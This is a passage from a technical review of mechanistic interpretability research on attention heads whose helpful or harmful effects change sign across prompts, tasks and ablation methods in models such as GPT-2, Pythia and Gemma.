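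Copy suppression may explain a puzzling result in the original study as well. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the direct effect of head 10.7 on Mary's lead became positive. McDougall and colleagues found that this head attends more to a name when the name movers predict it, so removing them should weaken its attention to "Mary". If most of the attention that remained on names fell on "John", the head would lower "John" and increase Mary's lead. (The same mechanism accounts for 39% of the self-repair they measured on this task.)

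It is less clear why such heads form. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the head might instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect.

### The same kind of head in other models

In GPT-2 medium, the equivalent head helps on the name task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found one active negative mover in this model, head 19.1. Like 10.7, it lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but it attends to the second "John", so it lowers the score of the wrong name. By their measure, it contributed more to the right name's lead than any other head.

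Merullo and colleagues also tried a second task, Colored Objects. Each prompt contains one solved example, a description of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Twenty-five of the 32 most important heads in its circuit for this task were also among the most important on the name task.

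Head 19.1 was not one of the shared heads. On Colored Objects, it put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, typically gave the colour words less than 5%, and had almost no effect on the answer. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to split its attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Doing the same to three "inhibition heads", which steer the mover heads' attention away from certain tokens, raised accuracy to 81.5%. Making both changes raised it to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

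This is strong evidence that head 19.1 keeps the same writing rule across tasks. But the experimenters had to know the right answer to direct the attention, so the result isn't evidence that the model could use the head this way by itself. The head's role also changed from helpful to idle, which is not a reversal.

The inhibition heads come closer to reversing their role. They help on the name task but do slight harm on Colored Objects, where replacing their output with output from another prompt increased the right answer's lead by about 1–3%. Merullo and colleagues found that the heads spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, whereas on the name task the repeated name guided them. The explanation is again that the heads perform a fairly fixed operation, but on Colored Objects they received poor information about where to attend.

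Later work suggests that helpful suppression also occurs outside GPT-2 medium. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked for the head that most supported the right name in each of three fully trained models from Pythia, an open model family with published training checkpoints. In all three, that head attended to the second mention of the repeated name and suppressed that name. It increased the right name's lead by 2.66 in the 160M model, 1.76 in the 410M and 1.59 in the 1B. Whether a negative mover is harmful on this task therefore depends on the model, even though these heads follow much the same rule.

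A role measured at one training checkpoint may also not hold at another. Early in training, all three Pythia models preferred the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" over a few middle layers of Pythia-160M. At step 2,000 this raised the right name's lead by 0.95, but at the end of training it lowered the lead by 4.12. Random vectors of the same size had nearly the same effect, so the change in sign came from losing the original information and did not depend on what replaced it. This reversal occurred between checkpoints on the same kind of prompt, and it involves everything stored at one token rather than a single head.

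### Copying from true and false examples

Copying, like suppression, is a fixed rule that can both help and harm. A few-shot prompt shows a model some solved examples, called demonstrations, before the real question. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models demonstrations with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, the prompt might label every vegetable as a "sport" and then ask about "beet". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy over 14 text classification datasets when the labels were correct and 37.4% when they were wrong.

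Halawi and colleagues converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer. Accuracy was similar with true and false demonstrations until about layer 13, roughly halfway through the network. After that, it rose with true demonstrations and fell with false ones, which suggested that heads in the later layers were copying the labels.

Halawi and colleagues scored each head on how much more it attended to the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the question than to other labels. On the toy data, the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, while random sets of five averaged −0.04. They called these five false induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. Setting the five heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations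 across the 14 datasets, even though they had chosen the heads using only the toy data.

If these heads copy whatever label the demonstrations give, they should help when the labels are true, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing the five heads lowered accuracy with true demonstrations by only 1.26 points on average. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points on Ethos, a hate speech dataset, but rose by 2.4 on AG News, a dataset of news stories labeled by topic. In a broader test, zeroing all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy by 10.2 points with false demonstrations and lowered it by 1.1 with true ones, a drop within the margin of error.

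Accuracy may be the wrong measure of how much these heads help when the demonstrations are true. If the right label is already ahead, a head that increases its lead leaves accuracy unchanged, so a logit difference would be more sensitive. However, Halawi and colleagues found that stopping the model early improved accuracy on most datasets even with true demonstrations, so the later layers may not help much on these tasks. They also note that zeroing a head can damage the model by producing activations that don't normally occur. These heads seem harmful with false demonstrations and close to neutral with true ones, at least for accuracy.

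The simple copying explanation is also incomplete. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) compared off-by-one addition, where every sum in the demonstrations is one too high, with false demonstrations. In both cases, the model appears to compute the ordinary answer first and then apply a change inferred from the examples. The study found two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. The five heads in GPT-J are therefore probably part of a larger circuit, which would help explain why removing them left most of the gap.

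### A possible reversal in how GPT-2 handles negation

The cases so far are mostly value reversals, or can be read that way. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report something that looks more like an effect reversal. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation such as "not", "never" or "can't", using eight templates. For each pair, they computed a Negation Effect Score (NES) for the same target word *t*:

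NES = log P(*t* after the affirmative text) − log P(*t* after the negated text)

The relevant heads were found by inserting activations from the affirmative sentence into GPT-2 small while it processed the negated one. The heads that raised the score most were concentrated in layers 4 to 6, with 5.11 and 4.4 among the strongest. Heads were selected on 938 pairs about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump") and tested on 402 others.

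Zeroing the selected heads raised the score on the test pairs for all five forms of negation. Al Mofael and colleagues then zeroed the top eight heads on xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, and the average score fell from 0.762 to 0.755. Zeroing random heads made little difference.

The researchers changed only the negated run, so any change in the score came from its second term. On the templates, zeroing the heads made the target word less likely after a negation, so the heads' effect on its log-probability was positive. On xNot360, the effect was −0.007. This measure doesn't depend on correctness, so a genuine change of sign would be an effect reversal.

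The reversal may not be genuine. The change on xNot360 is tiny, equivalent to making the target word about 0.7% more likely, and Al Mofael and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for it. They also chose the heads for their large effects on the templates, so a smaller effect elsewhere is to be expected, and an effect close to zero could easily be positive or negative by chance.

The sign of the heads' effect also depends on the baseline. Al Mofael and colleagues ran a "rescue" test in which they filled the zeroed heads with activations from the affirmative sentence, which amounts to resample ablation. This raised the score above its original value on both datasets, though only to 0.764 on xNot360, so the reversal disappears under this baseline. Zero ablation is a particularly doubtful baseline in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero.

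The score may also be misinterpreted, because Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive NES as a failure to handle negation. A model that handles negation correctly should make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after the same prompt without "not", and that gives a positive score. On the template about capitals, the average score was 2.04, meaning that negation made the target roughly eight times less likely, but they recorded a 100% failure rate. If a positive score indicates success, the labels "helpful" and "harmful" swap on both datasets, although the difference in sign between the datasets remains.

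Their explanation has the same problem. They suggest that the heads push the model towards affirmative statements on the templates, so removing them can help it respect the negation. But by their own scoring, removing the heads on the templates made the model handle negation worse.

Describing the comparison as templates against natural text is also an overstatement. Al Mofael and colleagues call the xNot360 pairs naturally occurring, but *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes it as specifically designed to test negation detection. Because of these problems, the study is not yet good evidence of an effect reversal, but it is a reason to run a better experiment with several baselines and more than one small model.

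### From single heads to whole models

A good case study can identify a rule that explains why a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Copy suppression is such a rule for head 10.7. If we know what the model is about to predict and whether it is right, we can predict whether the head should help or hurt. Finding rules like this one head at a time is slow, so Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a way to infer what a head does from its weights. For every pair of tokens, they calculate how strongly attending to the first would promote the second. A head that gives high scores to pairs like "France" and "Paris" maps countries to capitals, and one that gives them very negative scores suppresses capitals.

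Elhelo and Geva used heads' weights to predict how strongly they implement 20 relations, in six models of up to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the heads' actual outputs was 0.95 for name copying, whether or not the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 without the surrounding context and 0.36 with it. Elhelo and Geva conclude that some heads may switch operation depending on the context, and that a single head often implements several operations. Many heads therefore need more than one label for what they do, even before considering whether they help.

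A survey of heads' weights can't count reversals. The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but the sign of its effect on a prompt also depends on where it attends and which answer is right. The case studies can't show how often ordinary heads change sign either, because researchers chose the heads for being extreme. Head 10.7 attracted attention as one of the two most strongly negative of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the five GPT-J heads scored highest on a test designed to find label copying.

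## Experiments that ablate the same heads under different inputs

Researchers can test for reversals without first working out what a head does. They ablate the same heads on two kinds of prompt and check whether the effect on performance changes sign. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised and prompts that teach a rule by example.

### Memory heads and context heads

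If a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital, the model can answer "Rome" from the prompt or "Paris" from memory. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) argued that some attention heads, called memory heads, retrieve the memorised answer, while others, called context heads, retrieve the one in the prompt. They suggested that the two groups may serve in a "mutually exclusive capacity".

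They first looked at GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. They scored each head by how sensitive the model's loss was to it, once with the memorised answer as the target and once with the prompt's answer, and used the difference to identify memory heads and context heads. This sensitivity is an absolute value, so a head that strongly opposes an answer can score as highly as one that strongly supports it. As a check, they looked at which token each of the top 5% of heads of each type promoted most. Memory heads promoted the memorised answer much more often than context heads did, and the reverse held for the prompt's answer.

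Jin and colleagues then built an editing method, PH3, which gives each head a signed score. PH3 replaces the false answer in the prompt with a placeholder, lets that change reach the output through one head at a time, and measures the change in the prompt answer's lead over the memorised one. It then zeroes the heads that work against whichever answer the user wants. Across eight models, zeroing heads to favour memorised answers raised their average share from 49.7% to 93.7%. Zeroing heads to favour answers from the prompt raised their share from 50.3% to 88.8%.

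These large effects leave little doubt that the chosen heads matter on this kind of prompt, but they don't show whether a head pushes the answer in the same direction on other prompts. Jin and colleagues tested longer documents using heads they had chosen on single sentences, and pruning still raised GPT-J's share of memorised answers from 43.1% to 76.5%. But some models usually gave the memorised answer on documents even before pruning. LLaMA2-7B did so 95.5% of the time, compared with 46.3% on single sentences.

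### The same heads on more persuasive prompts

Li and colleagues used false paragraphs that almost always led models to answer incorrectly. Gemma-2b named the right capital on 94.1% of clean prompts, which contain no false claim, but on only 15.1% of prompts with one false sentence and 1.1% of those with a coherent false paragraph. Li and colleagues ran the ablations only on countries whose capital the model named correctly on the clean prompt.

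They first zeroed each layer's attention, its MLP, or both, and measured the probability of the memorised answer. Almost every removal lowered that probability on clean prompts and raised it on paragraphs, while the results on single sentences were mixed. Across 26 layers, only six attention modules and one MLP raised the probability on all three kinds of prompt when removed, and no complete layer did.

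Much of this apparently widespread reversal may just reflect the starting probabilities. In a related test on the paragraphs, the memorised answer had an average probability of 0.03, so removing a component could lower that average by at most 0.03 but raise it by up to 0.97. On clean prompts the model already favours the right answer, so most kinds of damage will lower that answer's probability. Random damage to the model would tend to produce the same pattern. The count is also one-sided, because it leaves out any component whose removal lowered the memorised answer's probability on all three kinds of prompt.

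The results for single heads are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer's probability after a single sentence, then removed the same heads on the paragraphs. As effects (intact minus removed), the results are:

| Head | False answer, single sentence | False answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, single sentence | Memorised answer, paragraph |
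| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.0 | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 15.6 | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 9.3 | −0.13 | +0.17 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| 13.5 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.07 |

Head 9.3 is the Gemma head described at the start of this reference. Head 13.5 reversed in the same way, while heads 8.0 and 15.6 opposed the false answer both times.

The paper's labels are confusing. Li and colleagues call all four heads "context heads" on the single-sentence prompts, and write that two of them, 9.3 and 13.5, become "memory heads" on the paragraphs. Jin and colleagues use "context head" for a head that supports the prompt's answer. On single sentences, removing these four heads made that answer more likely, so they had opposed it. In Jin and colleagues' terms, 9.3 and 13.5 went from memory heads to context heads.

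An effect reversal seems a likelier explanation for these two results than general damage to the model. The model usually failed to give the memorised answer on both kinds of prompt, so damage should mostly lower the false answer on both. Damage therefore can't explain why removing head 9.3 raised the false answer by 0.13 on single sentences. It might explain some of the 0.17 drop on paragraphs, although removing head 8.0 or 15.6 caused no such drop. A second baseline and a comparison with randomly chosen heads would strengthen the case for an effect reversal.

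Li and colleagues also removed several heads together, ranking them by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the memorised answer on paragraphs. Removing the top head increased this probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three increased it to 0.24, but removing the top ten increased it only to 0.14. Although removing any one of the ten alone had raised the probability, removing the other seven lowered it once the top three were gone.

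### What else changed between the prompts

Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to the degree of conflict between prompt and memory. But their paragraph prompts also differ from their single-sentence prompts in other ways. The paragraph about France, for example, is much longer, mentions the false capital three times instead of once, and ends in a question-and-answer format.

A follow-up suggests that any of these could matter. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on Li and colleagues' prompts and many variants. They didn't ablate any heads, so their results concern only the models' answers. Every model answered from the prompt more often when given coherent paragraphs, by a median of 19 percentage points.

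Smaller changes often had larger effects:

- **Wording.** With the standard question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital after a false claim. When the question was replaced by an unfinished sentence starting "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memorised capital 95.0% of the time.
- **Repetition.** Stating the false claim twice was enough to bring every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% answers from the prompt.
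- **Irrelevant text.** Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the claim and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In one Ministral model, the same text lowered it by 38.8 points.

Head 9.3 may be responding to length, repetition or format instead of coherence. Fouilhé and colleagues say the heads in Li and colleagues' study switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, but going from one sentence to a persuasive paragraph is not a slight change. A cleaner experiment would keep the final question identical, change one property of the preceding text at a time, and ablate the head at each step. It would also need to measure the effect of ablation on the logit difference, because prompts that shift the answer this much also push the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

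### Selecting heads that keep their sign

If some heads reverse, an editing method can try to avoid them. Li and colleagues built one called JuICE (Just Run Twice), which pushes a model towards either its memory or the prompt. It selects heads as follows:

1. Take a few example facts (four in the main experiments) and write each as a clean prompt, a single-sentence conflict and a paragraph conflict.
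2. Scale one head's output up or down, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes on each kind of prompt.
3. Discard the head if its score is negative on any of the three kinds.
4. Rank the remaining heads by their total score and keep the top five, or the top ten in larger models.

Step 3 filters out heads whose role reverses with the input. Suppose the goal is to favour memory, and that scaling a head up has roughly the opposite effect of removing it. Judging by the two kinds of conflict in the table, head 8.0 would pass as a head to boost because it supports the memorised answer on both. Head 9.3 would fail because boosting it would strengthen the memorised answer on single sentences but weaken it on paragraphs.

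JuICE then runs the model twice. It saves the selected heads' outputs during an ordinary first run and adds scaled copies of them during the second. It uses saved outputs because editing an early head changes the input to later heads, whose new outputs may no longer push in the direction that the selection step measured. The saved copies still do, although the later heads also add their new outputs.

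These are Gemma-2b's average accuracies (%) over six kinds of fact, such as capitals, authors and company headquarters. The right answer is always the memorised one.

| Method | Clean | Single sentence | Paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| PH3, heads chosen with 4 examples | 63.5 | 25.7 | 0.1 |
| PH3, heads chosen with 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
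| JuICE's heads, single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

We can't attribute the difference between PH3 and the single-run version to the filter alone, because PH3 only zeroes heads, while the single-run version can also amplify them. The comparison on LLaMA2-7B is more informative. PH3 with 200 examples did better than the single-run version on single sentences (82.0% against 74.4%) but worse on paragraphs (54.5% against 71.1%). We would expect this if some of the heads that PH3 finds with single sentences reverse roles on paragraphs.

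Li and colleagues chose JuICE's heads using only facts about capital cities, but the method also raised Gemma-2b's accuracy on paragraph conflicts about athletes' sports from 0.0% to 91.9%. Edits can therefore be reliable even when some heads reverse, provided that enough others keep their sign.

The filter does not address value reversal, however. A head that promotes the remembered answer on every prompt passes the filter, but boosting it does harm whenever the memory is out of date. Li and colleagues choose a different set of heads when they want the model to follow the prompt, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the memory or the prompt.

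### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) ablates heads in models that have to infer a task from examples. Each prompt labels four pairs of numbers "A" or "B" according to a hidden rule, and the model must label a fifth pair. The rules come from two families. A "hierarchical" rule might be that the numbers add up to more than 7, or that the second number is above 3. A "modular" rule is whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on both families, for a total of six settings. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

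Wang assigned roles in two stages. The first was a screen for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, plus those with the largest contributions overall. This left 20 to 30 candidates per setting. Wang then made pairs of prompts that ended with the same numbers but had examples following different rules, and measured how much of the difference in output each head carried directly:

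share = (change in output through this head's direct path) / (total change in output)

If switching the rule moves the output by 2 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and one head's direct path moves it by 0.4 in the same direction, the head's share is 0.2. Heads with a statistically reliable share of at least 0.05 were labeled "writers", and those at −0.05 or below were labeled "cancellers". The six settings had 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

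Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts per setting, with these results:

| Setting | Writers' effect (nats) | Cancellers' effect (nats) | Joint effect (nats) | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, cancellers removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical, 410M | +0.25 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | +0.56 | −0.16 | +0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | +0.32 | −0.15 | +0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
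| Modular, 410M | +0.39 | −0.16 | +0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Modular, 1B | +0.99 | −0.21 | +0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Modular, 1.4B | +0.49 | −0.13 | +0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

The effects of removing each group had the predicted signs in every setting, and replacing heads with their average output (mean ablation) gave the same signs. In the smallest model, the two groups' effects cancelled almost completely on the hierarchical task. Someone who removed all 14 heads together would have seen almost no average change and might have concluded that none of them mattered. The cancellation was less complete under mean ablation, where the joint effect was +0.17.

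Here, heads cancel each other out on the same prompts. No head changes its role, so this isn't a reversal of either kind.

Removing the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the intact models were barely better than random guessing. They may also have been no better than always giving the same answer. If the rules and number pairs are evenly distributed, the rule's condition is false more often than true, so always giving the label for "false" would score about 61% on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. Some of the gain could therefore come from a shift towards the more common label. Under mean ablation, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points, and removing the writers, which are supposed to help, raised accuracy in all three modular settings.

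It is also unclear how often the examples determine the right answer. In Wang's illustration, the pairs (3, 5) and (4, 5) have the label A, (1, 2) and (2, 3) have the label B, and the question is (6, 3). The intended rule labels a pair A if its sum exceeds 7, so the answer is A. But a rule that labels a pair A if its second number exceeds 3 also fits all four examples, and it gives B. On prompts like this, a head that opposes the "correct" label could be supporting an answer that fits the examples equally well.

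The role assignments are less vulnerable to label bias than the accuracy figures. A head that always favours B contributes the same amount to both prompts in a pair, so its share should be close to zero.

### From number rules to antonyms

Wang next kept the groups fixed and changed only the type of rule, which didn't reverse the groups' roles. When Wang tested the cancellers from one rule family on the other, they still opposed the correct label in all six combinations of model and direction.

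The next experiment ablated the same groups of heads in the 410M model on two vocabulary tasks, again with four examples per prompt. The cancellers still opposed the right answer when the model had to name a country's capital. But on antonyms, removing the six heads that were cancellers on the hierarchical task lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 nats, so their effect changed from −0.29 to +1.56.

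Three of the six heads (11.4, 12.0 and 14.3) also make up the complete canceller group from the modular task. Removing only those three on antonyms had almost no effect (−0.03, with a confidence interval that includes zero), so the large positive effect must depend on the other three (10.8, 13.1 and 19.15), either by themselves or in combination with the shared heads. Wang tested 11.4 separately and found a small positive effect on antonyms (0.069) and practically none on capitals.

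As Wang acknowledges, the output measure changed along with the task. The number tasks used the correct label's lead in logits over the wrong label, while the vocabulary tasks used only the right answer's logit. A head can raise that logit while narrowing the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and zeroing heads can also change that logit through the final rescaling. The 1.56-nat change could come from general damage to the model, in which case the right answer's lead might have changed much less.

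The result is also hard to classify as an effect reversal or a value reversal. Telling them apart requires an output that the tasks share and that is defined without reference to correctness. The number tasks end in A or B and the antonym task ends in a word, so they have no obvious output in common. Wang shows that a group of heads that hurts performance on one task can help on another, which is a good reason not to delete the heads permanently.

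Copy suppression may explain why the cancellers push against the correct label, but it doesn't explain their positive effect on antonyms. It can help or hurt, depending on whether the suppressed token is right. Almost all of head 11.4's direct push against the correct label comes from the labels in the examples, as expected if the head performs copy suppression. On antonyms, the right answer hasn't appeared yet, so suppressing earlier answers wouldn't directly raise its logit.

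Ranking heads by the size of their effects would not have separated the cancellers from the writers. Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest average effects in each setting, ignoring signs. On the hierarchical task, these lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers. A researcher using this method would have found mainly harmful heads on the hierarchical task and mainly helpful heads on the modular task.

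### Causal head gating

Ablating one head at a time shows only what that head does while every other head is on. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They freeze the rest of the model and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent so that the model predicts the right answers in a dataset as well as possible.

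A gate might end up open because the head is useful, or only because nothing pushed it closed. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates without any extra pressure first, and then continue from there in two separate ways. One adds a mild pressure to open every gate and the other a mild pressure to close every gate. The combination of results gives the head's role:

| Role | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
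| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating | Open | Open |
| Interfering | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed |

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to the attention heads of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets for maths, grammar and common sense. As a check, they switched individual heads on and off while holding the other gates at their fitted values. Removing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, removing interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads made little difference.

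They repeated the fitting ten times for each model and dataset, with different random seeds. Overall, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had the same role every time. On grammar, at most 1.5% of heads in any model were facilitating in all ten runs, and at most 0.2% were interfering in all ten. Roles were more stable on maths, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in all ten runs.

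The 84.0% figure includes heads that were facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in the rest, so it isn't the share of heads that reversed. The paper's other results give a lower bound on that share. In the 1B model on grammar, 72.1% of heads facilitated in at least one run, and 57.2% interfered in at least one. These percentages add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of the heads received both labels. The same calculation gives at least 19% in each of the other three models. It gives no useful bound for some models on the other datasets, where the two percentages add up to less than 100%.

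These are not reversals between inputs, because each set of ten runs used the same dataset. The seed changed which solution the fitting found, and therefore which other heads stayed on. The earlier toy formula shows how this can happen:

*m* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 3·*z*₁·*z*₂

The best result, *m* = 1, occurs when exactly one component is on. If a run ends with *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, the first component is labeled facilitating, because closing its gate would reduce *m* to 0. The second is labeled interfering, because opening its gate would reduce *m* to −1. Another run can end with the opposite values and swap the labels, even though the model and the inputs are identical.

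The method can also miss reversals between inputs because it fits one gate per head to the whole dataset. If a head helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, these effects mostly cancel out when its gate is fitted, so the head will tend to look irrelevant.

In a variation called contrastive gating, Nam and colleagues changed the inputs. The model had to do the same task, such as making a word plural, either from ten examples or from an instruction with one example. They looked for gates that preserved performance with one format and destroyed it with the other, fitted them on five tasks, and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was singular to plural, the gates meant to preserve the examples format lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%. The heads these gates removed were essential for instructions and mostly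 dispensable for examples, so their role changed from helpful to idle rather than from helpful to harmful.

### Fitting gates to different groups of inputs

Causal head gating can test whether a head's role depends on the input if researchers fit the gates separately to each kind of input. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions. They sorted the questions into four classes by whether the model was right and whether it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.5, then fitted gates for each class. They always used the model's own answer as the target, even when it was wrong.

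This target doesn't depend on correctness, so it can separate the two kinds of reversal. A head shows a value reversal if it supports the model's answer both when the model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong. It shows an effect reversal if it supports the answer in one case and opposes it in the other.

To reduce overconfidence, Ren and colleagues pool the heads that are facilitating on confident errors with those that aren't facilitating on confident right answers. They then switch off the six to eight highest-scoring heads on every question. This set can include a head that supports whatever the model is about to answer, and removing it would reduce confidence in right answers too. They report that calibration improved and accuracy held up on five benchmarks, so any such reduction seems to have been small on average.

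Under Ren and colleagues' written rule, a head is interfering if its gate stays open under pressure to open and closes under pressure to close. Nam and colleagues call such a head irrelevant. The mix-up doesn't affect which heads Ren and colleagues switch off, because they only distinguish facilitating heads from the rest, but it would affect any count of harmful heads based on their labels.

### What each design can prove

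All of these experiments produce heads with changing labels, but the changes mean different things:

| Experiment | What changes | What a change of sign would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, sentence to paragraph | The text before the answer | Effect reversal, if damage and the choice of baseline don't explain it |
| Wang, one rule family to another | The type of rule | Effect or value reversal, since the measure depends on correctness (no group reversed) |
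| Wang, rules to antonyms | The task and the output measure | The heads' usefulness depends on the task, but the type of reversal is unclear |
| Nam and colleagues, repeated runs | Which other heads are on | The head's role depends on other heads |
| Ren and colleagues, right to wrong answers | Whether the model is right | Effect reversal, since the target is the model's own answer |

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of effect reversal, though it comes from two heads in one small model. Wang's study uses more prompts and includes confidence intervals and a second baseline, but its main reversal coincides with a change of measure. Nam and colleagues cover by far the most heads but provide no evidence about whether effects reverse between inputs.

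Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang compare their sign changes with the effects of ablating random heads, a control that would help to rule out general damage. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows why this control matters. Huang used half of the prompts to pick the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effects on a copying task, then tested those heads on the other half. Their average effect was +0.41 nats, compared with +0.03 for random heads.

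The five heads that seem to be for copying also had an average effect of about +0.27 on simple arithmetic, a task the model always got wrong. Their extra effect on copying was not reliably larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat of the experiment gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274). Measuring accuracy would have hidden the effect on arithmetic, because accuracy was already 0% and couldn't fall further.

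Huang also found a programming error that would make the signs of measured effects nearly meaningless. An attention layer computes its heads' outputs separately and then mixes them. The code Huang inspected zeroed a slice of the result after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Its measured effects had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With this error, a "head" could easily appear to reverse between two kinds of prompt because different heads were contributing to the same slice.

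## How often effects cancel across a set of prompts

The heads in the last two sections came from studies in which researchers either were looking for unusual behaviour or tested a few heads closely. To find out how common reversals are, researchers would need the signed effect of many components on each prompt, but they rarely publish this. Most average the effects over prompts, and many also discard the sign.

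### Averaging can hide a component

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues calculated cancellation ratios for models of several sizes on the name task. Their prompts all used one sentence template and drew from the same six first names. Each ordered choice of three names gave one pair of prompts, making 120 pairs. Even with almost identical prompts, they report that positive and negative effects frequently cancelled.

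The ratio has a simple interpretation. If a component's positive effects add up to *P* and its negative effects to −*N*, and *N* is the smaller of the two, then

cancellation ratio = 1 − (*P* − *N*) / (*P* + *N*) = 2*N* / (*P* + *N*)

A ratio of 0.2 means that a tenth of the component's total effect goes against its usual direction. That tenth could come from one prompt with a very large negative effect or from many prompts with small ones.

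A high ratio doesn't require two distinct kinds of prompt. Suppose a component's effects follow a bell curve whose mean is half its standard deviation. About 31% of the effects would have the minority sign, and the ratio would be 0.44, even if nothing about the prompts predicted an effect's sign. Kramár and colleagues measured effects by the loss on the right answer, so their ratios also can't separate effect reversals from value reversals.

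Effects that cancel across prompts can make a fast search miss components. The search estimates effects from gradients and then properly tests the highest-ranked components. Suppose a component has a true effect of +3 on 60 prompt pairs and −2 on the other 60, for a mean of +0.5. If the estimates are +2.4 and −2.4, their mean is zero and the component ranks last. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 2.4, which puts it near the top.

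Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their estimates across prompts so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, but they leave it to others to measure how many components would otherwise be missed. Their formal definition of a component's true contribution instead uses the absolute value of the average effect, so opposite effects can still cancel.

### Forty-five components in Chinchilla

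An earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), recorded total effects prompt by prompt in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

They first calculated every component's direct effect on the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. They then measured the total effects of these 45 on 1,024 prompts. To do this, they took a component's output from one prompt, inserted it into a run on another prompt, and recorded how much the first prompt's correct letter gained relative to the average of the four letters. A positive number means the component carries information that favours the correct letter.

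The total effects varied widely across prompts. Head 30.26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. Lieberum and colleagues considered using total effects to filter out components whose direct effects are cancelled by later layers, but gave up on this partly because of the spread.

The other reason was that almost all 45 components, which the researchers had selected for supporting the right answer, had negative total effects when that answer was B. This is more interesting than general scatter because the letter of the right answer predicts the sign of the effect.

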